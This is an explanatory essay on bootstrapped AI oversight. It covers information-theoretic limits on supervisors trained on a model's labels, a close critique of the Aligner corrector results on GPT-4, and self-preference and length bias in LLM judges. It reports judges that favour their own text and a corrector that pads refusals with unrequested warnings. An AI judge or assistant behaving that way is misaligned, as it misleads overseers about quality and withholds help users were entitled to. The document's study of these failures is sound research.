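# Can a supervisor trained on a model's own labels correct that model?

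## Why it seems impossible, and what would count as success

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue a text and, with further training, to answer questions. Because human graders are slow and expensive, developers increasingly use one language model to check another. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that model graders now compare systems, supply the signal for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and filter machine-written training data. These graders also need training data, and the cheapest source is often another language model. Bootstrapped oversight means overseeing AI systems with supervisors that learned from the labels of AI systems, possibly over several rounds.

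In the strictest case, the model being corrected also wrote all of the supervisor's training labels. Suppose a large model reads ten thousand answers to everyday questions and rewrites each one to make it more helpful. A developer trains a much smaller model to produce such rewrites from a question and an answer. The large model then answers new questions, the small model edits those answers, and readers prefer the edited versions. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) built something close to this in *Aligner* and reported that editing improved GPT-4's answers, though human annotators and a second large model wrote some of the training edits alongside GPT-4. Such an improvement is puzzling when the small model seems to have learned all its editing from the large one.

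### The roles a supervisor can play

The large model in this setup is the teacher. A label is anything it produces for training, whether an answer, a verdict between two answers, a critique or a rewrite. A student is any model that learns from another model's labels, and a supervisor is a student that goes on to judge, criticise, edit or train its teacher. The teacher's first answer is its response to the question alone, and the teacher's own correction is what it produces when prompted to criticise and revise that answer.

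Most students start as models pretrained on a large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the setup above, the examples are ten thousand triples of question, answer and rewrite, and training adjusts the small model until it gives those rewrites a high probability. Models are also commonly trained on preference data, where each item contains a question, two answers and a label marking the better one.

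Supervisors come in several kinds. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to fill several of these roles at once, and one of their examples can illustrate every kind. A story describes a quiet king who does every chore himself, and its last words give his name as Minecraft Steve. A model asked to summarise the setting answers that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom, but misses that the kingdom is in a video game.

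| Kind of supervisor | What it reads | What it produces | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | a question with one answer or two | a score, or a choice of the better answer | picks a summary that mentions Minecraft over one that does not |
| Critic | a question and an answer | a written account of what is wrong | points out that the setting is a video game |
| Corrector | a question and an answer | a revised answer | places the medieval kingdom inside Minecraft |
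| Reward model | a question and an answer | a number, which serves as the signal in reinforcement learning | gives, say, 0.3 to the first summary and 0.8 to the revised one |

A reward model learns its scale from preference data, while a judge may be an ordinary language model with a suitable prompt. Judges that compare answers in pairs can detect small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors. Scoring each answer separately avoids this growth, but the scores are less stable, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023).

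### The information argument

A supervisor that learns about the truth only through the teacher's labels cannot be more accurate than the teacher. If the teacher gets a date wrong, its labels repeat the wrong date, and nothing in them distinguishes it from the correct ones. Training also adds copying errors. On this argument, the supervisor at best matches the teacher and is more likely to be slightly less accurate, so it is poorly placed to correct the teacher.

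Information theory makes the argument exact. Mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, measures how far learning B reduces uncertainty about A. Let X stand for the truth about some set of questions, T for the teacher and S for the supervisor. If X reaches S only by way of T, the data processing inequality holds:

$$I(X;S) \le I(X;T)$$

No processing of the teacher's output T, including summarising, filtering or training on it, can increase the information it carries about the truth X. S is derived entirely from T, so it adds nothing to what T already carries about X. T and S together therefore carry the same information about X as T alone, and S can't carry more than the two together.

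Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to models that learn from their own outputs. Random sampling doesn't help, because it adds no information about the right answer. At best, each round of training preserves the information the model had, and in practice some is usually lost. In an example from their own work, a judge model had to infer from a conversation what standards a reply should meet, then grade the reply. When each version of the judge learned from the previous version's verdicts, the share of replies it accepted fell each round until it rejected nearly all of them, even though the replies had not changed.

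### What the inequality leaves open

The inequality is a theorem, so any way around it has to rely on something it does not cover. It bounds information, which is different from good behaviour. For example, a teacher that answers every yes-or-no question wrongly scores zero, even though its answers carry complete information about the truth. A student that reversed each answer would score 100% with no more information than the teacher had, although someone would have to tell it to reverse them.

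Computation makes the same difference in less contrived cases. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's sense, the coded messages already carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans and decoding adds none, but only the decoded messages are useful. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the classical theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. They point to AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play with only the rules of a game and no human games to learn from. That example supports the general point better than it supports bootstrapped oversight, because no rules determine which of two essays is better in the way that the rules of chess determine who has won.

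A language model's first answer can fail to use what the model knows in the same way. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that self-training cannot create information and argue that the gains come from "hidden knowledge", which is hard for the model to produce but easy for it to recognise. In the worst case, finding the response a model rates most probable is computationally intractable, but calculating the probability of a given response is easy. When the researchers drew 50 responses and kept the one the model rated most probable, accuracy was often higher than with the usual method of choosing the most likely next word at each step. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a different failure to use knowledge, in which most of the models it covers tended to leave an error in their own output uncorrected but fix the same error when it appeared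 as someone else's.

Linear regression provides a counterexample to the strong objection that a student cannot in principle outperform its only source. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a teacher that fits a weighted sum of input features to noisy data. The student has the same capacity and fitting rule, but it is trained only on fresh inputs labeled with the teacher's predictions. With too few labels the student learns too little, and with too many it reproduces the teacher's noise. In a middle range its expected error is strictly lower than the teacher's, because a limited number of labels cannot convey every detail of the teacher's rule and the details lost are disproportionately noise. The fresh inputs contain no information about the true rule, so the student has no more information about it than the teacher, as the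 inequality requires, yet it predicts better. Linear regression is very different from editing prose, so the result doesn't show how often a language model will outperform its source.

The other way out is that the premise often fails, because a real student has sources of information besides the teacher's labels. It reads the questions and answers itself, and its pretraining may well have included the date that the teacher has wrong. Pretraining seems to matter a good deal for weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger student learns from a weaker teacher's labels and outperforms that teacher. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of snapshots saved during the pretraining of two families of open models. Only students from later snapshots beat their weak teachers. Yao and colleagues limit their claim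 to language models and grant that some theoretical settings produce the effect without pretraining.

The objection still implies a limit on what the supervisor can correct. The student will not correct a mistake that the teacher makes in both its answers and its labels if nothing in the student's pretraining contradicts it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes this limit as a ceiling and adds that, to keep improving, a system needs channels through which its current model "can be proved wrong".

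### Four explanations for an apparent gain

If a supervisor seems to improve its teacher, labelling may have been easier than answering. In the logic puzzles that Saunders and colleagues use as an example, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions may take a lengthy search, while pointing to one condition that a proposed solution breaks takes only reading. Checking a prose answer can also be split into smaller tasks, such as checking one figure or comparing two paragraphs, and a teacher may do each of these more reliably than it writes the whole answer.

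The generation–verification gap measures this advantage. *Mind the Gap* (2024), by Song, Zhang and colleagues, defines it as the rise in average quality when a model filters or reweights its own answers by its own scores. If 60% of a model's answers are right, and 75% of the answers it marks as correct are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a simpler version, which compares the accuracy of one answer with the accuracy of the answer that a selection rule picks from several. The gap is not always positive. Song and colleagues found it at or below zero in nearly every test of their smallest models, even though those models answered a fair share of the questions correctly. It also depends on the form of the label. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that written critiques were catching up with plain verdicts as models grew, so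 a model may be able to tell that an answer is flawed but not say why.

Averaging could also explain a gain. Random labelling errors vary between attempts or labellers, and a student that learns from many labels tends to smooth them out. Shared errors, which recur across attempts or labellers, remain however many labels are averaged. Using several models as labellers therefore helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as capability rises. Combining labels from five capable models may therefore remove much less error than combining labels from five labellers whose mistakes are independent.

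A third candidate is that information entered from outside the teacher. It can come from the student's pretraining or from an anchor, which is information about the right answer that does not come from the teacher, such as a human label, a reference solution or the result of running a piece of code. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey sources of reward and warn that the less feedback rests on independent evidence, the more vulnerable it becomes to correlated errors and to models that exploit it. Anchors are easy to overlook because a method's description may give only one line to a handful of human-written edits or a filter that compares answers with a key. A frozen copy of the teacher is not an anchor, because it holds no more information than the teacher had when it was copied. It may well stop later versions from drifting,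 though, and Li and colleagues count frozen judges among the outside signals that can keep a loop healthy.

Finally, the measured gain may not be real. A judge biased toward long or elaborate answers will reward a supervisor that makes answers long and elaborate. A judge may also show self-preference, favouring its own text more than the quality warrants. Collecting more verdicts does not fix this. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) considers the standard model of pairwise verdicts, in which the chance that one answer wins depends on the difference in quality plus a bias term for elaboration. If the quality of every elaborate answer is raised by some amount and the bias term is lowered by the same amount, the model predicts the same verdicts. The verdicts therefore cannot show how much of an answer's success comes from quality. This held in 48 sets of real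 verdicts, and 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. Progress requires either a few trusted labels or a design that shows the judge the same content in a plain and an elaborate version.

How much this matters depends on the judge. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, chose the elaborate answer in every pair that Xu and colleagues matched for content, while the strongest of their fifteen judges showed no such bias. Many of the experiments on supervisors date from years when the available judges were weaker.

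### Three tests

At a minimum, a supervisor must beat the teacher's first answer. This test is too easy if that answer is weaker than it could have been. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed work on self-correction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found studies that began from poor prompts, or that let only the correcting step search the web. They ask that studies start from the "best-possible" initial response, meaning one produced with real effort and with the information that the correcting step will have.

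A stricter test compares the supervisor with the teacher's own correction. If prompting the teacher to criticise and revise its answer already yields the whole improvement, then training a supervisor has stored that improvement in a form that takes less computation to use. That may be useful, but the supervisor has corrected nothing that the teacher could not correct by itself. The comparison should also give both sides similar amounts of computation, since a teacher that can choose among ten attempts will often do better than one with a single attempt. In the literature up to May 2024, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks with only a prompt to guide them, and in several studies revision made the answers worse. A supervisor for those models therefore has to beat both the teacher's first answer and its revised one.

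The strictest test requires the same result on a measure independent of the teacher, because using the teacher as the judge can rank a better supervisor below a worse one. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and two models get those same 80 right plus some of the others, so that model A scores 85 and model B scores 95. If both are graded against the judge's answers instead, A scores 95 and B scores 85, because a question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts as a mistake, while a question both get wrong counts as correct. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal always happens on questions with two possible answers when the models are right wherever the judge is right and sometimes elsewhere.

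A judge can agree closely with human experts and still misstate a model's score. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time can be off by 15 points in either direction. Statistical methods can remove this bias using some true labels, but when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such method cuts the number of true labels needed by more than half. With 500 answers checked against the truth and unlimited labels from such a judge, a researcher can estimate the model's score no more precisely than with 1,000 checked answers alone.

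## A corrector trained largely on GPT-4's edits that improved GPT-4's answers

Outside developers cannot retrain GPT-4, because OpenAI sells access to the model without releasing its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A corrector avoids this problem by revising GPT-4's answers instead of changing the model. Ji and colleagues trained a corrector on a set of edits, more than half of which GPT-4 had written. GPT-4 was also the main judge, and it rated the corrector's revisions better than its own original answers more often than it rated them worse.

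People wrote about a third of the edits used to train the corrector. The hardest question about the result is whether the improvement in GPT-4's answers depended on those human edits.

### Who wrote the edits, and under what instructions

For the training data, Ji and colleagues gathered 27,000 questions from public collections, including chatbot conversations that users had shared. Eight open models then answered them. These models had between 7 billion and 33 billion parameters and included two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models and Stanford's Alpaca. Removing duplicates and poor answers left 57,000 question–answer pairs.

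GPT-4, the larger Llama2-70B-Chat and a team of crowdworkers revised these answers. None of the original answers came from GPT-4, so GPT-4 never edited its own text while labelling, and the corrector was never trained to correct GPT-4's answers. Having GPT-4 edit only text it hadn't written may have helped, because models tend to overlook errors in their own text.

The researchers report each labeller's contribution as a percentage of the raw corpus, and the three figures add up to 76.98%. Dividing each figure by that total gives the labeller's share of the corrections. A last quality filter then cut the 57,000 corrections to 50,000, but the researchers did not publish a breakdown of the removed edits by labeller. The final column below therefore gives each labeller's possible range, from the filter removing as many of that labeller's edits as it could to removing none.

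| Labeller | Share of raw corpus | Share of corrections before the last filter | Possible share after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43.19% | 56% | 50–64% |
| Crowdworkers | 27.10% | 35% | 26–40% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 6.69% | 9% | 0–10% |

Whatever the filter removed, people wrote at least a quarter of the final training set.

GPT-4 had more information when editing an answer than it has when answering a question. According to its instructions, it would receive a set of restrictions and a critique explaining how the answer broke them. The prompt that Ji and colleagues printed in an earlier draft has a line for the restrictions that the answer violated, but they don't say there who or what identified the violations. The restrictions are an anchor in a broad sense, since the researchers' principles for a good answer did not come from GPT-4.

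The instructions also required GPT-4 to remove harmful content with as few changes as possible, use no outside information and leave a harmless answer untouched. In the prompt's example, someone asks how to embarrass a person who embarrassed them. The original answer suggests interfering with the person's belongings and telling others about their flaws. The edited version drops both ideas and recommends building confidence.

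The crowdworkers first wrote a harmless answer. Then, looking at both that answer and the original, they wrote a correction that was also helpful. GPT-4, however, was prompted only to remove harm.

### What the corrector learns

Ji and colleagues trained correctors of three sizes. The smallest, with 2 billion parameters (2B), started from Google's Gemma, and the 7B and 13B versions started from Llama 2. Training was ordinary fine-tuning, with the original answer added to the input. If $x$ is the question, $y_o$ the original answer, $y_c$ the correction and $\mu_\phi$ the corrector with parameters $\phi$, training minimises

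$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\right]$$

This average is small when the corrector gives a high probability to the labellers' corrections. The corrector learns to imitate edits and never receives a score for quality, so any standard of quality it acquires must come from the edits or from its pretraining.

The researchers also relate this objective to the combined system of answering model and corrector. Let $\pi$ be the answering model. The combined system could arrive at the correction $y_c$ from many different first answers $y_k$, so its probability of producing $y_c$ is a sum over all of them:

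$$\pi'(y_c \mid x) = \sum_k \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_k, x)\,\pi(y_k \mid x)$$

No term in the sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as the single term for the original answer $y_o$. Taking negative logarithms reverses the inequality:

$$-\log \pi'(y_c \mid x) \le -\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x) - \log \pi(y_o \mid x)$$

The last term does not depend on the corrector. Training the corrector therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of the whole system.

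This guarantee is weak for GPT-4. The original answers in the data came from much smaller models, and GPT-4 would almost never produce those exact texts, so the last term is very large and the bound rules out little. The derivation gives a reason to expect the corrector to work on the models whose answers it saw in training, but only experiments could show that it works on GPT-4.

Before training on real corrections, the corrector went through a warm-up in which it learned to copy the original answer. A good edit usually keeps much of the original, so a corrector that can already copy only has to learn what to change. Ji and colleagues found that the warm-up improved the final results and worked best with 10,000 examples or more.

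The researchers also found a direction in a trained corrector's internal activity that controls how much it changes an answer. Pushing the activity one way made the corrector copy the answer, and pushing it the other way made it rewrite heavily. The amount of rewriting varied almost linearly with the size of the push. In scans of one answer that the corrector changed and another that it mostly copied, the activity differed mainly in the early layers, which the researchers take as evidence that the amount of editing is set early. These results show that the corrector has learned a general tendency to edit more or less, but not that it edits most where an answer is worst.

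### What the headline numbers measure

GPT-4 and human annotators scored a corrector by comparing each first answer with its revision. GPT-4's instructions were to ignore safety and watch for padding when judging helpfulness, and to decide which answer was more harmful or toxic when judging harmlessness. Both prompts discouraged ties. The score is the net win rate, which is wins minus losses, divided by all comparisons including ties.

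The draft gives the counts behind some of these rates. In one test, GPT-4 revised its own answers with a prompt from Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its answers according to written principles. On one set of questions, the revised answer was more helpful 277 times, tied 289 times and lost 130 times. The net win rate is

$$\frac{277 - 130}{277 + 289 + 130} = \frac{147}{696} \approx +21.1\%$$

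The 21% score is the share of comparisons the revision won (40%) minus the share it lost (19%). It doesn't measure how much more helpful the answers became, because a slightly better answer counts the same as a far better one. With 696 comparisons split this way, the standard error is nearly 3 percentage points, so a difference of two or three points between methods could easily be luck.

For GPT-4, the 7B corrector scored +17.5% on helpfulness and +26.9% on harmlessness. Each figure averages results from two test sets, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, which consist of questions chosen to provoke harmful answers. Ji and colleagues used 700 questions from each.

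The abstract reports an average helpfulness gain of 68.9% across eleven models, but the body of the paper reports 21.9% for the same corrector and models, because the two figures come from different test sets. The 21.9% is the average gain on two sets of safety questions, BeaverTails (27.6%) and HarmfulQA (16.1%). The 68.9% is the average gain on writing empathetic replies to emotional messages (82.5%) and summarising dialogues (55.2%). Weaker models account for most of the difference. On the empathy test, the gain was above 89% for nine of the eleven models but only 27.7% for GPT-4, and GPT-4's gain on summaries was 6.2%. GPT-4's average gain on those two tests was therefore 17.0%, almost the same as its 17.5% on the safety questions.

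The next table shows GPT-4's results on the safety questions and the change on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The 70B corrector appears only in the draft.

| What revised GPT-4's first answers | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B corrector | +10.3% | +28.9% | −0.5% |
| 7B corrector | +17.5% | +26.9% | −1.2% |
| 13B corrector | +29.5% | +22.6% | −0.2% |
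| 70B corrector (draft) | +21.7% | +30.5% | −1.0% |
| GPT-4 with a constitutional prompt | +20.0% | +9.7% | – |
| GPT-4 with self-critique (published) | +26.6% | +15.3% | – |
| GPT-4 with self-critique (draft) | +27.2% | +19.2% | – |

Helpfulness rose with corrector size up to 13B and then fell, while harmlessness followed no clear pattern. None of the four sizes improved GPT-4 on TruthfulQA.

On questions with known answers, which come closest to the strictest test, the corrector barely improved GPT-4's scores. With the 7B version, GPT-4's score rose by 0.11% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, and by 0.72% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It rose by 1.89% on HumanEval, or about three of its 164 programming problems. These scores may not be based entirely on answer keys, because Ji and colleagues say that they calculated accuracy where a correct answer existed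 but also compared the quality of the solution steps where accuracy was low.

The same corrector helped weaker models more, raising Alpaca-7B's scores by 11.8% on TruthfulQA and 9.4% on MATH. The information argument predicts this pattern. A corrector that learned from GPT-4, from people and from its own pretraining can contain information that Alpaca lacks, but it probably contains few facts that GPT-4 lacks. Its improvements to GPT-4's answers mainly concerned what to refuse, how to refuse it and how much to explain.

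### GPT-4's own corrections

The two prompting methods in the table let us compare the corrector with the teacher's own correction. They also show that the first answers were easy to improve, since GPT-4 raised their helpfulness by 20 to 27 points with a prompt alone.

The 7B corrector improved the helpfulness of GPT-4's answers by 9 points less than self-critique did, but improved their harmlessness by nearly 12 points more. Ji and colleagues write that the corrector surpasses the prompting methods on both measures, which is wrong for GPT-4's helpfulness. The claim is more accurate for the three weaker models in the comparison, where the corrector had the highest helpfulness score on all three and the highest harmlessness score on two.

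One of those scores is probably missing a minus sign. The published comparison gives Alpaca2-7B a helpfulness score of +20.00% with the constitutional prompt, but the draft gives Alpaca-7B −20.0% with the same prompt, and the harmlessness figures for the two models match. If the sign is wrong, the published version overstates how well prompting worked on that model.

In the draft, the 13B corrector beats GPT-4's self-critique on both measures, by between 1.7 and 5.2 points depending on the test set. These leads are small given how much chance can move the scores. The published version also puts self-critique's harmlessness gain almost 4 points lower than the draft does, a change larger than the 13B corrector's average lead in the draft. On this evidence, the 13B corrector was about as good as GPT-4's self-critique and possibly better.

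These figures compare GPT-4's revisions and the corrector's revisions with the first answers, not with each other, and two methods can score similarly by winning on different questions. The prompts for GPT-4's revisions also differed from the instructions it followed as a labeller. A closer comparison would have GPT-4 edit its own answers using the labelling rules and a critique from the same source. If those edits were as good as the corrector's, the corrector would only have learned what GPT-4 could already do when someone pointed out the fault.

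Ji and colleagues had some of the Llama 2 models revise their own answers with the constitutional prompt, gave the revised answers to the corrector, and compared the versions before and after correction. For Llama2-70B-Chat, the corrector's version scored +28.5% on helpfulness and +1.8% on harmlessness, so the corrector improved on the model's own revisions. However, Llama2-70B-Chat wrote at most a tenth of the training edits, so this is mostly a case of other labellers' edits improving its answers. The draft reports no such test for GPT-4.

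Giving the teacher more attempts is another fair comparison. Ji and colleagues tested the corrector against generating five or ten answers and keeping the best. Across eight open models, which did not include GPT-4, the corrector scored an average of 12 to 19 points higher on the safety questions.

A corrector's edits can also be used to train the answering model to write the corrected answers itself. In the draft, a 70B model that the researchers had instruction-tuned gained 38.3% in helpfulness when the 13B corrector edited its answers. When it was fine-tuned on corrections and used without the corrector, it gained only 8.2% over the original model. In a direct comparison, its new answers lost to the corrected ones by 53.1% on helpfulness and won by 8.9% on harmlessness. The model had traded some helpfulness for safety. Helpfulness suffered more with methods that train on preferences between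 the original and corrected answers. Two such methods left Alpaca-7B between 39% and 51% less helpful than before, measured by net win rate. Success in correcting a model's answers therefore does not guarantee success in training the model on those corrections.

### Terse refusals and longer answers

The average length of GPT-4's answers rose 61% after correction, from 79.82 to 128.39, so a judge's bias toward long answers could explain part of the gain. The average length of answers from Anthropic's Claude 2 more than tripled, from 26.49 to 89.70. Claude 2 also had by far the largest helpfulness gain of the eleven models on the safety questions, at about 64%.

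Length cannot explain all of the gains, though. Alpaca-7B's answers stayed almost the same length after correction but gained about 37% in helpfulness. The corrector shortened the answers of all three Llama 2 chat models by roughly a quarter, yet on the safety questions two of the models gained in helpfulness and the third, Llama2-70B-Chat, stayed about level. On AlpacaEval, a public ranking, the 2B corrector raised the length-adjusted score of a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, from 55.0% to 58.3%. This suggests a real improvement, but a much smaller one than the figures on safety questions imply.

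For GPT-4, the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of refusals, because GPT-4 often refused a question in one line. Ji and colleagues say that the corrector improved such answers by adding information. In one of their examples, a user asks for legitimate brothels in Tokyo that admit foreigners, and GPT-4 replies that it cannot help. The 13B corrector also refuses, but adds a warning against sex with minors, which the question had not mentioned, and suggests joining a community group to meet people. A judge might prefer the longer reply because it explains itself, but it still doesn't answer the question, and the user may reasonably feel accused of something.

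In a contrasting example, a user wanted a clever way to insult someone's intelligence without offensive language. GPT-4 offered a mild line and added a reminder to be kind. The 7B corrector deleted the line and kept the advice to be respectful, which most people would call a safer but less useful answer.

The researchers report that GPT-4's refusals scored low on harmlessness as well as helpfulness. A one-line refusal can hardly hurt anyone, so the low scores suggest that the measure also rewarded warnings and explanations. The 26.9% gain in harmlessness may partly reflect replies that discuss the danger at greater length. Such replies are reasonable to want from an assistant, but writing them is different from catching dangerous advice that GPT-4 had given.

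All of these judgements depend on what GPT-4 likes in an answer, and GPT-4 was comparing edited text with its own.

### How independent the human ratings were

Human raters gave verdicts close to GPT-4's, which suggests that those verdicts were not peculiar to GPT-4. When the 2B corrector revised GPT-4's answers, its net win rate on helpfulness was 14.0% according to people and 12.5% according to GPT-4. On harmlessness, the rates were 25.4% and 29.2%. The figures were also close for the three other answering models that the researchers checked.

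The strength of this agreement as evidence depends on what the raters saw, and Ji and colleagues describe the process in two ways. In one place they call it a double-blind evaluation, meant to address the worry that longer answers win unfairly. In another they say that GPT-4 first gave a judgement with detailed reasoning and that the annotators then carried out a "secondary verification". People who check a verdict after reading the argument for it will tend to agree with it. If the ratings came from the second process, they are weak evidence that people would have reached the same verdicts on their own.

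The paper reports agreement rates of 85%, 82% and 80%, but all three compare groups of people (quality inspectors, crowdworkers and the research team), so they don't show how often people and GPT-4 chose the same answer. GPT-4 and the human raters could produce similar overall scores and still disagree on many questions, because a question on which only GPT-4 preferred the revision can offset one on which only the human raters did.

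The check was also narrower than it first appears. The researchers say it used three test sets, but for all four answering models, GPT-4's helpfulness and harmlessness figures match the earlier results for HarmfulQA alone. It covered only the smallest corrector, so no published human check covers the 7B and 13B results. In the check, GPT-4's honesty improved by about 1%, but in the main results it fell by 0.5% on TruthfulQA with the same corrector.

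The raters may not have been neutral either. The draft describes one annotation team, with 28 full-time crowdworkers, under a heading that covers both evaluation and annotation. Crowdworkers wrote about a third of the training edits. If the same people later rated the answers, they were judging a model that had learned partly from their own idea of a good answer. Their approval would still show that the corrector had learned what they taught it, but it would be weaker evidence that other readers would agree.

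Even so, the human evaluations make it unlikely that the whole gain came from a bias in GPT-4's judging. The people who compared the two answers saw GPT-4's reasoning, but they could still have rejected many of its verdicts, and they did not.

### Whether GPT-4's edits would have been enough

If the gain is at least partly real, one possible source is GPT-4's edits. GPT-4 could already make answers safer, and it may have done so more consistently when editing with the rules and a critique than when writing its own answers. The corrector would then have learned to make similar edits without being given the rules. Training on tens of thousands of edits could also have made the corrector less prone to GPT-4's occasional editing lapses.

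The crowdworkers' edits are the other main possible source of the improvement, and the editing instructions offer some support for this. GPT-4 was instructed to add no information and change as little as possible, yet the trained corrector made GPT-4's own answers 61% longer and turned short refusals into paragraphs. Those changes resemble what the crowdworkers were asked to do, which was to make answers helpful as well as harmless. This evidence is only suggestive, because GPT-4 may not have followed its instructions closely. Even the example in its prompt adds advice that the original answer did not contain.

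The correctors' pretraining could also have contributed. Ji and colleagues gave a trained corrector an extra instruction to put helpfulness first, with no new training, and its revisions of GPT-4's answers then beat its ordinary revisions by 21.73% on helpfulness. That gain was as large as the 7B corrector's gain over GPT-4's first answers. The corrector could already write more helpful replies, and training on the edits may only have brought out part of that ability.

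Llama2-70B-Chat also wrote part of the corrector's training data, but correction improved its answers little on the safety questions, and with the 7B corrector its helpfulness on HarmfulQA fell by 6.6%. Ji and colleagues suggest in the draft that the corrector had come close to its limit because it had learned partly from that model's edits, which is the information argument applied to this case. But GPT-4 wrote more than six times as many of the edits, and its answers improved much more. The 70B corrector, trained on data from the same labellers, also raised Llama2-70B-Chat's helpfulness by 20%, so the labels alone did not set the smaller corrector's limit. The results better fit the researchers' other explanation, which is that Llama2-70B-Chat's first answers were already strong and were not flat refusals, as GPT-4's often were, so there was less to fix.

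A direct test would train three correctors on equal numbers of edits, one on GPT-4's edits, one on people's and one on a mix of both, and run all three on GPT-4's answers. Ji and colleagues don't report training a corrector only on GPT-4's edits. They did train correctors on other preference datasets, but tested those only on Alpaca-7B's answers, where a gain is much less surprising.

If a corrector trained only on GPT-4's edits kept most of the 17.5% gain in helpfulness and the 26.9% gain in harmlessness, then GPT-4's edits, with help from the researchers' rules, would be enough to train a corrector that improves GPT-4's answers. If only the harmlessness gain remained, that would match how the work was divided between GPT-4 and the crowdworkers, and the helpfulness gain would be due to the crowdworkers' edits.

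## Judges that favour text from themselves and their relatives

A biased judge can show an improvement where there is none. If a corrector rewrites 1,000 answers without making them better or worse, and a judge that never declares a tie picks the edited version 600 times, the net win rate is +20%. With no ties, a judge that picks the edit with probability p gives a net win rate of 2p − 1, so each percentage point of bias towards the edits adds two points to the score. A judge that picked edits of equal quality just under 59% of the time could produce the 7B corrector's +17.5% on the helpfulness of GPT-4's answers.

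Bias can also hide an improvement. If the edits make 600 answers better and 400 worse, but the judge wrongly picks the original in 100 of the 600, the score falls from +20% to zero.

A judge could bias such a comparison by favouring its own text, text from related models, longer text, or text that meets a standard the judge shares with the model that labelled the training data.

### Self-preference and real quality

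Much of the interest in self-preference goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. Each model then compared one of its own summaries with one from another source. In one test it had to choose the better summary, and in another the one it had written. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders, because models often favour an option for its position. When the order changed, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases and Llama 2 in 89%.

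GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time, and all three models favoured their own. The researchers could detect this bias without human ratings, because the chances two models give their own summaries of being better, on the same pairs, should add up to 100%. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 70% chance against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a 50% chance, at least one of them is wrong. The actual totals exceeded 100%.

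Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favoured their own summaries because they recognised them. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 identified their own summaries over 90% of the time, and their preference for those summaries increased with their ability to recognise them. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, showed the same relationship. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes self-preference. It is also unclear whether GPT-4, the strongest of the three models, preferred its own summaries because they were better.

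An answer key can settle that question when exactly one of two answers is correct, because it shows whether a judge that picked its own answer was right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used such pairs from tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The better a model was at a task, the more often it chose its own answer, and the more often that choice was correct. When the two strongest judges preferred their own mathematics answers, they were right more than 95% of the time.

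The same judges did badly when their own answer was wrong. Qwen2.5-72B, the best performer, chose its own wrong answer over a correct one in 86% of such mathematics pairs. This is compatible with the other result because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 95 of 100 pairs. If the judge picks its own answer in all 95 and in 86% of the remaining five, about 96% of its votes for itself are correct. Those five pairs matter most for supervision, because a supervisor is useful only where the teacher has made a mistake.

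Even the 86% may not measure favouritism. A model that misunderstands a problem may find the same mistake convincing whoever made it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. Only the extra support for the judge's own answer counts as self-preference:

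$$\Delta s = s(\text{own losing answer}) - s(\text{another model's losing answer})$$

To measure self-preference, the control is how often a judge picks another model's losing answer over the same better answer. Across 37,448 comparisons that reproduced four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. About half of the experiments still showed a statistically significant bias. In the new runs, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong mathematics answers a 54% chance of winning, 20 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, but this comparison covers only 20 questions.

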